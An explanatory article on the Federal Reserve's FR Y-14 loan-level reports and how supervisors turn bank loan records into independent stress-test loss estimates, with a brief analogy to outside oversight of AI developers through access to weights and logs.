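# Loan-level regulatory reporting and independent supervisory models: the Federal Reserve's FR Y-14 and its lessons for AI oversight

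## Why bank supervisors run their own loss models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the country's largest banks and judges how much each would lose in a bad recession. Each bank knows more about this than the Federal Reserve does, because it made the loans and has the applications, property valuations and history of late payments. An outsider working from the bank's published accounts sees little more than a total for each broad type of lending. The bank also gains if its loans look safe, because the rules let a safer-looking bank operate with less shareholder money at stake.

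Supervisors can't use market prices to check the value of most bank loans, because those loans never trade. Banks carry them in their accounts at cost, less an allowance for expected losses. In the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), regulators partly justified this treatment by the banks' "information advantages about the quality of the loans they underwrite". Those advantages also make it hard for supervisors to check what a bank reports about its own risk.

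The Federal Reserve collects banks' loan records and makes its own estimates of their losses. Banking groups with $100 billion or more in assets must file the FR Y-14, a set of annual, quarterly and monthly reports. Much of the data is loan-level, with one record per loan, credit facility or account. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Reports*, the data support the models behind each bank's capital requirement, and examiners also use the data in day-to-day supervision.

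### Capital and the stress test

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. A bank with $100 of loans might fund them with $90 of deposits and other borrowing and $10 of shareholders' money. If the bank loses $4 on the loans, the shareholders absorb the loss and the bank can still repay everyone else. If it loses $12, it owes more than it owns. A bank that "holds more capital" funds more of its lending with shareholders' money and less with debt, which is different from keeping more cash in a vault.

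In *Smoothing the Stress Test* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026), the economist Juan Matias De Lucchi explains how regulators express capital as a ratio. The numerator is common equity tier 1 capital, which is essentially shareholders' equity. The denominator is risk-weighted assets, a total in which a US Treasury security counts for nothing, most mortgages count at half their value and most corporate loans count in full. A large bank must keep this ratio above the sum of a fixed minimum of 4.5%, a surcharge that applies only to the eight most systemically important banks, and the stress capital buffer. Of the three, only the buffer depends on the Federal Reserve's own assessment of the bank's risk. A bank that falls below the total faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

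The buffer comes from the supervisory stress test, the Federal Reserve's own estimate of how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The Federal Reserve writes the scenario, and in the 2026 version unemployment rises 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall 30%, commercial property prices fall 39% and share prices fall 58%. It then uses its models to project each bank's revenue, expenses and losses over nine quarters and identify the bank's lowest capital ratio in that period. For the 32 banks in the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve projected nearly $708 billion in losses and a fall in the combined capital ratio from 12.8% to 11.2%. The fall is small relative to the losses because the banks would still earn revenue, which would offset much of the losses.

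Since 2020 the following formula has turned that fall into a requirement, with every term a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

A hypothetical bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. In the stress test, it loses $20 billion of capital by the worst quarter, after counting the revenue it would still earn, and it plans to pay $5 billion of dividends. The loss equals 4% of risk-weighted assets and the dividends 1%, so the buffer is 5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum brings the required ratio to 9.5%, or $47.5 billion of capital. If the estimated loss were $15 billion instead, the buffer would be 4% and the requirement $42.5 billion. As long as the buffer stays above its 2.5% floor, each dollar cut from the estimated loss frees a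 dollar for the bank to pay to shareholders or use to support new lending.

The 2026 results have not changed any bank's buffer. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve's Board voted to leave the existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could take public comment on its models. Governor Michael Barr dissented. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected to freezing the buffers at "outdated levels" and argued that putting the models through public comment would make the tests stagnate. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Board went ahead, voting 6–1 on 30 September to seek comment on scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts with the 2028 test.

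### Two estimates of the same loss

The largest banks must also run their own stress tests, applying their own models to their own portfolios under the Federal Reserve's scenario and reporting the results. Supervisors use these company-run tests to judge how well a bank plans its capital, but the bank's capital buffer is based on a supervisory model that the Federal Reserve builds and runs itself. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal to publish the models in full, lists as its first principle of model design that projections should be independent of the banks' own.

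The obvious reason, as the worked example above shows, is that a bank would profit from every loss its model missed if that model set its buffer. This incentive does not prove that any particular bank understates its losses.

An honest bank can also misjudge its losses, because a model fitted to its own history reflects only the conditions it has experienced. In 2009, regulators warned that after the fall in house prices, banks' past losses on home loans might be a poor guide to future ones.

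Supervisors also run their own models to make banks' results comparable. If two banks make similar loans but use different models, their loss estimates can differ because of the models rather than the loans. A single supervisory model treats both banks alike. The Federal Reserve openly accepts that this makes its models less tailored to each bank, since they do not try to capture every peculiarity of a bank or its plans for the future. A bank with an unusual business may therefore fairly complain that its own model describes it better.

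This kind of independence is also limited, because the supervisor uses its own equations but gets most of the data for them from the banks.

### The 2009 test and the need for data

Before the financial crisis the Federal Reserve had no comparable estimate of its own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, concluded in *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) that regulators had required banks to run stress tests but paid the tests little attention. The guidelines were more than ten years old, each bank designed its own test, and no bank had to report the results unless a regulator asked. Regulators and bank officials told the GAO that the tests had not put the banks' whole portfolios under stress. Many large banks were also paying out capital through dividends and buybacks, and the Federal Reserve later judged that they had not given due thought to the possibility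 of a long downturn.

By early 2009 the public doubted that the biggest banks could survive. Between late February and late April, the federal bank regulators tested the 19 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banking groups) with more than $100 billion in assets. Together they held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. The regulators had to gather much of the data for this exercise, called the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, as they went.

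Each bank made the first estimate of its own losses and revenue for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios, one matching the consensus forecast and one worse. To anchor the projections, regulators gave the banks a range of plausible loss rates for each of 12 types of loan. For ordinary first mortgages in the worse scenario, the range was 7% to 8.5% over two years. A bank could submit a figure outside the range but needed strong evidence, especially for a figure below it.

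More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts then reviewed the submissions. The regular filings were not detailed enough, so the teams requested more data. For mortgages, they asked every bank for the same breakdown of its portfolio by credit score, loan size relative to property value, location, year of origination and quality of paperwork. They ran their own benchmark models on this data and adjusted the banks' projections where they differed from the models' estimates. The Federal Reserve reported that the two sets of estimates for credit cards were fairly close.

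The regulators had some models of individual mortgages, but these relied on outside data. GAO describes a commercial-scale database, used by the Federal Reserve in building its benchmarks, that covered most of the US mortgages that lenders had bundled into securities. Those mortgages may differ from the ones a bank keeps on its own books. For the loans banks kept, the templates divided each portfolio into smaller groups than any regular filing did, but still reported groups rather than individual loans.

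Ten of the 19 banks turned out to need more capital. Nine raised it from private investors, and the tenth, the car-finance company GMAC, got it from the Treasury. Bankers, rating agencies and regulators told GAO that publishing the results had helped to restore confidence. In the first year, losses across the group generally ran below half of the two-year estimate, roughly as one would expect, since the scenario was deliberately worse than the forecast. But GMAC lost $2.4 billion on first mortgages in 2009 alone, against $2 billion projected for both years. GMAC's officials said they had sped up the recognition of future losses, so timing may explain some of the excess.

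### From special requests to the FR Y-14

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law to come out of the crisis, made stress tests permanent. It required the Federal Reserve to test large banking groups every year and the groups to run their own tests. In 2018, Congress narrowed the annual requirement to groups with $250 billion or more in assets and required periodic tests for those with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

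An annual test could not rely on emergency requests for data, so on 7 September 2011 the Federal Reserve proposed the first two regular reports, the annual FR Y-14A and the quarterly FR Y-14Q, for the same 19 companies. It published the notice implementing them on 29 November. Under the timetable in the Federal Reserve's *Capital Plans; Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities* (2011), the first quarterly data would describe the banks' positions on 30 September 2011 and arrive by mid-December.

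Loan-level reporting came in two stages. From the start, banks reported corporate loans and commercial property loans individually in the quarterly report, but they reported mortgages and credit cards in segments of loans with similar risk. In its 2011 proposal, the Federal Reserve asked what it would cost to collect loan-level data on household lending too. In April 2012, it proposed a new monthly report, the FR Y-14M, with one record for each mortgage, home equity loan and credit card account. The Federal Reserve (2012) gave final approval to the revised reports at the end of May, effective 30 June 2012.

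The first corporate loan records covered every large loan but lacked some of the facts that a default model needs. They came largely from the banks' loan accounting systems and included items such as the amount, the maturity and the bank's internal risk rating of the borrower. In the Federal Reserve's *OMB Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing information collection* (2012), staff acknowledged that these items were not enough to produce an independent probability of default, the chance that a borrower defaults in a given period. The bank's rating could not replace the missing facts because it was the bank's own conclusion about them. The staff proposed about 35 more items, including figures from the borrowers' own accounts.

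### More data or less

Supporters of detailed collection want the supervisor to be able to do the whole calculation without relying on the bank's conclusions. They can point to risks that totals hide. For example, a homeowner may be up to date on a second mortgage but behind on the first, and the second loan looks healthy until someone matches both records to the same house. Detail also lets the supervisor use existing data to investigate a new kind of problem, without having to request more in the middle of a crisis.

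The case for collecting less data starts with cost. The Federal Reserve estimates that the reports take banks about 762,000 hours and cost them about $55 million a year. That spending achieves very little if coarser data would give nearly the same loss estimate, or if a field goes unused. The Federal Reserve partly accepts this argument. Its 2025 proposal would drop items that the stress test no longer needs, but it would also add new ones where the models miss risks. Evidence on how far the extra detail changes or improves the loss estimate could therefore address much of the disagreement.

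People who assess AI systems from outside have a similar problem. The company that built a model has trained it, tested it and watched it in use, and it gains if the model looks safe. Outsiders who can only send in questions and read the replies can check some of the company's claims but must take others on trust, so evaluators and regulators ask for more. They may ask for the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), for logs (stored records of the requests a system received, what it produced and what actions it took), or for controlled access, which lets them run specified tests while the developer keeps the model. Logs are the most similar to loan records because they document what happened. A bank that files its loan records still owns the loans, but a developer that hands over its weights gives the recipient a working copy of the product, which they can run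 and alter.

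## What banks file on the FR Y-14 and who may see it

The FR Y-14 consists of three reports. Most of a bank's projections about itself go in the annual one, the FR Y-14A. There the bank projects its balance sheet, income, losses and capital under the Federal Reserve's scenarios and, where the rules require it, under a scenario of its own. It must also explain in writing how it made the projections. The Federal Reserve's public page for the report, *FR Y-14A*, lists five schedules, or sets of related tables, which cover the projections, the scenarios, capital instruments, operational risk and planned changes to the business.

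The other two reports mainly describe what the bank already holds. According to the Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14Q*, the quarterly report includes schedules for wholesale loans (to companies and on commercial property), securities, trading positions, counterparties, revenue and operational losses (from events such as fraud or lawsuits). It also covers car loans, small-business loans and some other retail lending. Mortgages, home equity loans and credit cards go in the monthly FR Y-14M.

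### Individual records and totals

Only some of the schedules are loan-level. The main ones differ in what a single row describes:

| Report | Schedule | One row describes |
|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14A | Summary | A line of the bank's projected accounts |
| FR Y-14Q | Corporate loans and commercial property loans | One credit facility |
| FR Y-14Q | Retail, such as car and small-business loans | A segment of similar loans |
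| FR Y-14Q | Securities | One security |
| FR Y-14Q | Trading | The bank's exposure to one market price or group of prices |
| FR Y-14Q | Counterparty | One trading partner, for the largest exposures |
| FR Y-14Q | Revenue | One type of income or expense |
| FR Y-14Q | Operational risk | One loss event, in the loss history |
| FR Y-14M | First mortgages and home equity | One loan or credit line |
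| FR Y-14M | Credit cards | One account |

In the retail schedules, a bank groups its loans by traits such as credit score and region and reports totals for each segment. The Federal Reserve's published answers to banks' questions describe the US car-loan and small-business schedules this way. A supervisor can see from the totals that one segment has more late payers than another, but can't follow a particular car loan from month to month.

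Banks report their trading books differently, because thousands of contracts may depend on the same interest rate. They report sensitivities, the amounts they would gain or lose if one price or rate moved by a set amount. A hypothetical bank might report that it would lose $2 million for every 0.01 percentage point rise in five-year interest rates. The bank calculates that figure with its own pricing systems, so the Federal Reserve receives the result without the underlying contracts.

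Two banks can also calculate different sensitivities for the same contracts if they make different assumptions. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the May notice adopting the latest changes to the reports, addresses this problem for sensitivities that measure how the value of a bank's derivatives responds to doubts about whether its counterparties will pay. Banks must now calculate these sensitivities using common assumptions, including a 10-day margin period of risk, which is roughly the time a bank needs to close out its trades with a counterparty that has stopped posting collateral.

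### A corporate loan

The Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14 Q*, the 2012 instructions for the corporate loan schedule, set a minimum committed balance of $1 million for reporting a loan facility. The committed balance is everything the bank has promised to lend. If a bank agrees to lend a furniture maker up to $40 million, the facility counts as $40 million whether the company has drawn $25 million or nothing. The bank files a separate row for each facility, even when the borrower is the same.

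The 2012 instructions covered only loans that the bank grades on its commercial credit rating system. Banks approve many small-business loans by automated score instead, and those belong in the retail schedules. A $1.5 million loan to a furniture maker could therefore have its own row at one bank and be part of a segment total at another, depending on how each bank evaluates small firms.

The row identifies the company and its industry and gives the bank's internal rating of it. It also lists the amounts committed and drawn, the origination and maturity dates, the interest rate and how many days late any payment is. The bank enters the type of collateral in item 36 and its market value in item 93. Item 26 ties the loan to a line in the bank's public financial statements, so the supervisor can compare the rows with the published total.

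Items 52 to 82 come from the borrower's own accounts and include its total assets, total liabilities, short-term debt and net income.

Banks have left the items blank for many other borrowers. Until now, they have not had to report certain financial data about nondepository financial institutions (NDFIs), which are lenders and funds that take no deposits, such as private credit funds. In 2024 the LSTA, a trade association for the corporate loan market, summarised the Federal Reserve as saying that less than half of the committed exposure on the corporate schedule came with data on the borrower's financial health. The Federal Reserve had expanded the schedule in 2012 to collect such data.

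### New fields from 31 December 2026

The Board has extended items 52 to 82 to NDFIs, starting with data for 31 December 2026. It exempts special purpose entities, shell companies that often hold a single pool of assets, because the items generally do not fit them. A bank may leave an item blank if it lacks the information, but the Board expects the data to be as complete as possible and says supervisors will follow up on relevant omissions.

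Banks must also report what type of NDFI each borrower is. Since 31 March 2026, they have done this in item 26, using the same five categories as in their public statements. The Board considers these categories too broad for stress testing and is adding a separate field with more detailed ones.

Three more fields concern financial sponsors, typically private equity firms that control the companies they invest in. For every corporate borrower, not only NDFIs, the bank will report whether a sponsor controls it and, if so, the sponsor's name and identifier. A sponsor must own at least 25% of the borrower to count, and if there are several, the bank names the largest. The fields should let the Federal Reserve add up a bank's loans to separate companies that share a sponsor, a concentration that is hard to spot from the borrowers' names.

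Another new field covers covenants, the promises a borrower makes in the loan contract. A company might promise to keep its debt below four times its annual earnings. The bank will report whether the loan has a financial covenant, whether the borrower has broken it and whether the two sides then amended the contract. The Board wants this information because borrowers break covenants more often, and much earlier, than they miss payments. It left out non-financial covenants after a commenter pointed out that banks would struggle to define a violation consistently.

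Banks will also report the closing fees, facility fees and unused-commitment fees they charge on corporate and commercial property loans. A loan with a low interest rate and high fees can earn as much as one with a high rate, so the rate alone can mislead a supervisor about how the bank has priced the risk. To fill gaps in the collateral data, banks must now report a collateral value for every secured facility. If a bank doesn't revalue the collateral regularly, it reports the value at origination.

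### A mortgage

Mortgage records are more uniform than corporate ones. Take a hypothetical couple who borrowed $400,000 in 2021 to buy a $500,000 house in Ohio. Under the September 2022 draft of the Federal Reserve's *Instructions for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing information collection*, their bank sends a text file each month with one line per loan and a vertical bar between fields. The couple's line would begin like this:

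`A1047|20210415|20210601|OH|43085|400000|500000|0.80|0.80|1|36|28|740|1|1|3|1|1|1`

The closing date, first payment date, state and ZIP code follow the loan number. The next fields give the loan amount, the value of the house and the ratio between them, 0.80. The second 0.80 is the same ratio with any other loans against the house included, and it is unchanged because the couple has none. The next 1 means that they gave full proof of their income. Their debt payments take 36% of that income, housing costs alone take 28%, and their credit score was 740.

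The last six codes begin with two 1s, which mean that the couple live in the house and that the bank classed the loan as prime. The 3 means that the loan is conventional and has no private mortgage insurance. The remaining codes mean that the bank has first claim on the house, that it made the loan through its own branches or website, and that the rate is fixed for 30 years.

Nearly all of these facts date from the day the couple borrowed, but other fields track what has happened since. In answers to banks' questions, the Federal Reserve (2017) refers to fields for the current interest rate, the current payment and the stage of any foreclosure. Further fields show whether the borrower is keeping up with payments, though what they show depends heavily on how the terms are defined. In June 2020, when many borrowers were in forbearance (an agreement to pause payments), the Federal Reserve told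 banks to keep reporting home equity loans with their status from before the pause until the pause ended. A borrower who had been up to date in March could therefore still look up to date in August without having paid anything since.

The loan number must stay the same for the life of the loan, so analysts can join the monthly lines into a history. If the bank forecloses and takes the house, it keeps reporting the loan until it sells the property. After the sale, it may continue reporting for up to 24 months, until it can supply the total debt, the net amount recovered, any insurance payout and the sale price. The Federal Reserve can use these figures to calculate the loss given default, which is the share of the balance that the lender doesn't recover.

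Banks file records for mortgages they own and for those they service for other owners. For the serviced loans, and for loans acquired in a merger, they may report several origination facts, including the debt-to-income ratio, on a "best efforts" basis. The records are therefore likely to be least complete where another lender approved the loan.

Home equity loans have a similar file. A separate address-matching file lets supervisors pair first and second loans on the same house. Banks file portfolio totals alongside the individual mortgage and card records.

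### Who files and when

The Board counts 35 respondents, 33 of which file the monthly report. They include US bank holding companies, the US holding companies of foreign banks, and savings and loan companies that are not mainly in insurance or commerce. The Board measures the $100 billion asset threshold as an average over the latest four quarters.

The annual report, with data for 31 December, is due on 5 April. Most quarterly schedules are due 47 days after the quarter ends, or 52 days for the December quarter. The monthly files describe the last business day of the month, according to the Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14M*, and are due by the 30th day of the following month. For the fourth quarter, banks report trading positions as of the date the Federal Reserve picks for the stress test's market shock, which can fall anywhere from 1 October to 1 March.

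A bank files the detailed schedule for a portfolio only if the portfolio exceeds a materiality threshold. Banks in the strictest regulatory category, which contains the eight most systemically important US banks, must file if the portfolio averages more than $5 billion over four quarters, or more than 5% of the bank's Tier 1 capital (shareholders' equity plus certain similar instruments). In the Board's example, a bank that crosses either threshold on 30 June must file the quarterly schedule for the September reporting date, without a reminder from the Board.

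The percentage test matters only to a bank with less than $100 billion of Tier 1 capital, since 5% of a larger sum is more than $5 billion. A bank with $40 billion would have to file full loan data once a portfolio passed $2 billion, while the biggest banks would not have to until it passed $5 billion. In the 2022 instructions, banks in the least strict category had a limit of 10% instead of 5%. For portfolios below the threshold, the Federal Reserve receives mostly totals, some of them on a supplemental schedule meant to fill such gaps.

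A bank that doesn't understand a field can submit a question. In its May 2026 notice, the Board said it had answered 76 of 89 outstanding questions. Until it gets an answer, a bank must report according to its best understanding of the instructions, which two banks may well interpret differently.

### The legal power to collect

Filing is mandatory. The Bank Holding Company Act lets the Board require reports on a bank holding company's financial condition and its systems for controlling risk. The Dodd-Frank Act's stress-test mandate adds to that power, as the Federal Reserve explains in its supporting statement. Other statutes extend the reporting to savings and loan companies and foreign banks' US holding companies. A bank may omit an item if a foreign law forbids disclosing the information, but it must then send a legal analysis of that law and a summary of the omitted exposures.

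However, the Board cannot change the reports quickly, because it normally publishes a proposal and takes comments first. Supervisors may therefore still need an emergency request for facts the reports don't already include. For example, the Board proposed the NDFI, sponsor, covenant and fee fields on 21 June 2024 and wanted the first data for 30 September of that year. It adopted them in May 2026, and the first filings should arrive in February 2027, covering a date 27 months later than planned.

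### Confidentiality

The Federal Reserve releases none of the data it receives on the FR Y-14. Anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Federal Reserve withholds this data under exemptions 4 and 8 of the act.

Exemption 4 protects commercial or financial information that its owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A figure the bank has already published therefore isn't confidential. Exemption 8 depends on the document's purpose and covers material related to reports on a financial institution's condition that a regulator uses. The FR Y-14 closely fits that description, so a bank's loan file would probably remain exempt from disclosure even if someone showed that parts of it were not commercially sensitive.

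One commenter on the 2024 proposal strongly supported collecting more data on NDFIs and asked the Board to make it public, rather than keep it confidential, for the sake of financial stability. The same commenter urged the Board to keep monitoring NDFI risks at banks with less than $100 billion in assets. Another commenter worried that even in a confidential filing, figures such as short-term debt could reveal what a fund was doing.

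The Board refused to publish, replying that the reports are confidential supervisory information and that it didn't expect to disclose what banks report about an individual NDFI's activities. For smaller banks, it pointed to ordinary supervision and other regulatory reports, and said it could ask for more data if necessary.

The Board's refusal is easy to defend for data on individual borrowers. Competitors could use a fund's debt and earnings against it, and a fund doesn't agree to publish them when it borrows from a bank. Its reply on the public interest is weaker, because the Board didn't discuss publishing totals by type of fund and type of collateral. Investors could learn something about where the risks lie from such totals, which wouldn't reveal any single fund's accounts.

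### What outsiders have instead

Some totals are public through other filings. As Vermillion (2026) explains in the *ABA Banking Journal*, banks used to report all their NDFI loans on one line of the call report, the public financial statement that every US bank files. Regulators changed the instructions in May 2024, and banks with more than $10 billion in assets now divide these loans and commitments into five categories: mortgage credit, business credit, private equity funds, consumer credit and other intermediaries. An outsider can see how much a bank lends to private equity funds, for example, but not which funds borrow or how much debt they carry.

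The Federal Reserve publishes the scenarios, the reporting instructions and a summary of the stress test results. Anyone can read the instructions to learn which facts the supervisor has about a loan, including the code for a 30-year fixed rate.

Outsiders also have the model documentation, which the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish every year. An outside economist can use it to argue that an equation treats some loans too harshly or too gently, but can't rerun the calculation for a particular bank without the loan records. The bank can run its own records through the published equations, so greater openness about the models helps it more than it helps the public.

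## How loan records become the supervisor's own loss estimate

For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve mostly kept its 2025 equations while it took comments on a revised set it had proposed in October 2025. It listed a few exceptions, such as a wider adjustment for credit card losses that a bank shares with a partner company. The other proposed changes did not affect the 2026 results.

Staff first fit each equation to past loan records from many banks, to measure how strongly factors such as a low credit score or a rise in unemployment are associated with default. They then apply the fitted equation to each bank's latest records under the recession scenario.

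### Preparing the records

Staff filter the past data before fitting an equation to it, because faulty records would distort the result. Extreme values can be especially harmful, since a loan entered at $40 billion instead of $40 million would outweigh hundreds of correct ones. Other errors look ordinary. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) reports that some past credit card records showed a change in the credit limit when the limit had not changed. This seems to have happened mostly with accounts that were late or over their limit, which matter a great deal to a model of how much customers borrow before they default.

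Staff must also choose between fields that measure nearly the same thing. The card schedule has three fields for lateness: days past due (item 53), billing cycles past due at the billing date (item 86) and billing cycles past due at the end of the month (item 87). A customer who catches up between the billing date and the end of the month counts as late under item 86 but not item 87. Different parts of the 2025 card model relied on different fields, and the Federal Reserve has proposed to standardize them.

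The loss estimates also depend on which years of data the model uses. The 2025 card model used no data from 2020 or later. Adding the pandemic years without adjustment would have made it much less sensitive to unemployment, because defaults stayed low, partly thanks to government support, while unemployment soared. Staff proposed adding those years with an extra term that treats 2020 and 2021 as exceptional. Whether that treatment is right depends on whether the government would step in again, which more loan data could not have shown.

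### Adding the local economy

The models for first mortgages, home equity loans, credit cards, car loans and commercial property use state or local economic data. The Federal Reserve's scenario covers only the country as a whole, so staff have to derive state and local projections from it and match them to the loans in each place.

The Federal Reserve's 2025 models based each area's path on how closely it had followed the national figures in the past. If house prices in one county have tended to move 1.2 times as much as national prices, a 30% national fall is projected as a 36% fall in that county, and a bank with many mortgages there gets a higher loss estimate.

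The Federal Reserve has proposed to apply the national change to every area instead. House prices would fall 30% everywhere, and unemployment would rise 5.5 percentage points, from 3.5% to 9% in one county and from 6% to 11.5% in another. Location would still affect the estimate through each area's starting point. The Federal Reserve's reason is that the areas that suffered most in the last recession may not suffer most in the next. That is a fair point, but the change would also remove a warning about banks that concentrate their lending in a volatile housing market.

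### The expected loss on one loan

For most types of loan, according to the Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models*, staff multiply three numbers for each quarter:

expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability of default in that quarter. LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the balance the lender would lose in a default. EAD, or exposure at default, is the balance the borrower would owe when they defaulted.

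Take an invented company with a $2 million credit line, of which it has drawn $1.2 million. Companies in trouble tend to draw on their credit lines, so assume that it would draw half of the remaining $800,000 before defaulting. The EAD is then $1.6 million. With an LGD of 40% and a quarterly PD of 2%, the expected loss for the quarter is:

0.02 × 0.40 × $1,600,000 = $12,800

The bank will lose about $640,000 if the company defaults and nothing if it doesn't. The $12,800 expected loss becomes useful when staff add it to the expected losses on thousands of other loans. If the PD stayed at 2% for all nine quarters, the company would have about a 17% chance of defaulting, and the expected loss over the whole test would be about $106,000.

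### The corporate model

To calculate the probability of default (PD) for a corporate loan, staff use three fields from the FR Y-14Q: the borrower's country, industry code and internal bank rating. If the borrower is publicly traded, they start from a company-specific PD from a model that links a firm's value to its credit risk. For any other borrower, they convert the bank's rating to a common scale and use the average PD for companies in the same country, industry and rating category.

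The Federal Reserve's list of key variables for the corporate model includes the bank's rating of the borrower, but none of the figures from borrowers' financial statements that the Fed sought in 2012 to produce an independent probability of default (PD). Two banks that rate the same private company differently can therefore get different PDs for it.

Staff then project how the PD changes in the recession, using separate equations for different industries, ratings and countries. These equations use variables such as unemployment, economic growth and corporate bond yields. The starting LGD depends on fields such as the type of facility, the business line that made the loan and where the bank ranks among creditors. Staff recalculate the LGD each quarter as the PD changes. If the loan is already in trouble, they set the PD to 100% and base the LGD on the reserve the bank has set aside for it.

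The EAD for a credit line comes from the drawn and committed amounts in the record:

EAD = drawn balance + drawdown rate × (committed balance − drawn balance)

In the invented example, the drawdown rate was 50%. The Federal Reserve bases the real rate on defaulted credit lines in the Shared National Credit database, which covers large loans made jointly by several lenders. A small company with one bank may behave differently, but the same drawdown rate applies to its credit line.

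### The mortgage model

The main FR Y-14M fields in the first-mortgage model are the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio at origination, whether the rate is fixed or adjustable, the payment status and the unpaid balance. The Ohio couple's record has all of these, as well as their debt-to-income ratio, which is not among the model's key variables.

The model sorts mortgages into four states: current (payments no more than 89 days late), impaired (90 to 179 days late), in default (180 days or more late) and paid off. Each quarter, a current loan can stay current, become impaired or be paid off, while an impaired loan can stay impaired, become current again, be paid off or default. A loan that starts as current therefore takes at least two quarters to reach default.

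If 3% of loans like the couple's become impaired in the first quarter of the recession and 30% of those default in the second, the chance of default by the end of the second quarter is 0.03 × 0.30, or 0.9%. If the couple still owe $370,000 and the LGD is 35%, the expected loss to that point is about $1,170.

Five equations give the chances of moving between states. Each adds up the borrower's traits and the economic conditions, with weights taken from past data, to produce a score *z*. A standard formula, the logit, turns the score into a probability:

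probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Increasing a score from −4 to −3 raises the probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, but increasing it from −6 to −5 raises the probability only from 0.2% to 0.7%. A recession that adds the same amount to everyone's score therefore raises the probability most for borrowers who were already risky.

To estimate the loss given default (LGD), staff first estimate how long the bank would take to sell the house after a default, using separate equations for states where courts supervise foreclosure. They then use that time, house prices and the loan's characteristics to estimate the loss. The Federal Reserve found that it had overestimated the time for loans liquidated in recent years. It has proposed using the same period for every loan, equal to the 75th percentile of the times for loans liquidated between 2005 and 2019.

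The equation for the size of the loss relies on commercial data about mortgages bundled into securities, much as some of the regulators' benchmarks did in 2009. Banks now report what they recover on their own foreclosed loans, but the Federal Reserve doesn't list those records as a source for this equation.

### What totals hide

Aggregate data can show how much a bank has lent and the average loan-to-value ratio, but portfolios with the same total and average can have very different losses. For example, two banks might each hold two mortgages on houses worth 100 each. One bank has two loans of 75, and the other has a loan of 50 and a loan of 100. Both banks have lent 150 at an average loan-to-value ratio of 75%.

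If house prices fall 25% and every borrower defaults, each house sells for 75. Ignoring selling costs, the bank loses nothing on the first pair. On the second pair, it recovers the 50 in full but only 75 of the 100, so it loses 25 out of 150, or 16.7%. The 25 left after repaying the smaller loan belongs to that borrower, so it can't cover the loss on the larger one.

The size of the price fall determines how much this matters:

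| Fall in house prices | Loss on loans of 75 and 75 | Loss on loans of 50 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 25 (16.7%) |
| 30% | 10 (6.7%) | 30 (20%) |
| 50% | 50 (33.3%) | 50 (33.3%) |

Once prices have halved, no property is worth more than its loan, so the average gives the right answer. At the 30% fall in the 2026 scenario, the average is misleading. The Federal Reserve's commercial property model applies the same reasoning to each loan, setting LGD to the larger of zero and 1 − (property value / committed balance). Staff also reduce the property value to allow for a forced sale.

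Average scores can also misstate default risk. Two borrowers with scores of −4.5 in the logit formula each have a 1.1% chance of default. If they scored −3 and −6 instead, their average score would be the same, but their average chance of default would be 2.5%.

Second mortgages are another reason to keep the records separate. If a house sells for $300,000 after costs and the first lender is owed $280,000, only $20,000 remains to repay a $50,000 home equity loan. The home equity lender loses 60% of its loan, which no one could calculate from that loan alone.

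These examples are a stronger argument against using a single total than against using totals for well-chosen segments. A table that separated loans above and below 80% of the house's value would put the loans of 50 and 100 in different rows and give the right loss. Evidence is needed to determine how much accuracy the Federal Reserve gains by going from fine segments to single loans. Banks want finer distinctions in at least some parts of the models. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms and banks, joined other industry groups in asking the Board to reduce "over-aggregation" and use more segments.

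### Portfolios modelled from charge-offs

For some loans, the Federal Reserve projects the net charge-off rate instead of estimating PD, LGD and EAD separately. This rate is the share of the balance that a bank writes off, less anything it later recovers. Staff use this method for US small-business loans, student loans, business credit cards and most consumer loans other than mortgages, cards and car loans.

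Banks report most of these portfolios in segments. For the US loans, staff project each segment's charge-off rate mainly from its rate in the previous quarter, its risk characteristics and economic variables such as unemployment. They then average the projected rates, weighted by segment size. Suppose a bank has $3 billion of small-business loans in a safer segment with a projected quarterly rate of 0.5%, and $1 billion in a riskier segment with a rate of 2.5%. The projected losses are $15 million and $25 million, for a portfolio total of $40 million, or 1%.

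A model of charge-off rates by segment needs far less data, but it gives the supervisor less to examine. A rise in charge-offs could mean that more borrowers are defaulting or that the bank is recovering less from each one, and the rate alone doesn't show which. If a bank changed its lending standards without changing the traits that define its segments, the model's estimates wouldn't reflect the change until losses began to appear.

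Car loans fall in between. Staff estimate the chance of default from individual loans in a credit bureau's files, then apply the result to the segments that banks report. For some small or foreign portfolios, they use even simpler methods, such as a fixed loss rate based on past periods of stress.

### The trading book

The banks do much more of the calculation for their trading positions. The Federal Reserve writes the global market shock, a set of sudden changes in share prices, currencies, commodities, interest rates and the prices of credit securities. It applies the shock to banks whose trading assets and liabilities are at least $50 billion, or at least 10% of their total assets, except banks in the least strict regulatory category. According to Morgan Stanley's *2026 Annual Disclosure* (2026), eight firms faced the shock in 2026, applied to the positions they held on 15 October 2025.

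For assets that rarely trade, such as securitized loans and some defaulted bonds, staff multiply the market value the bank reports by a loss rate. At a 20% loss rate, a bank with $500 million of such assets would lose $100 million.

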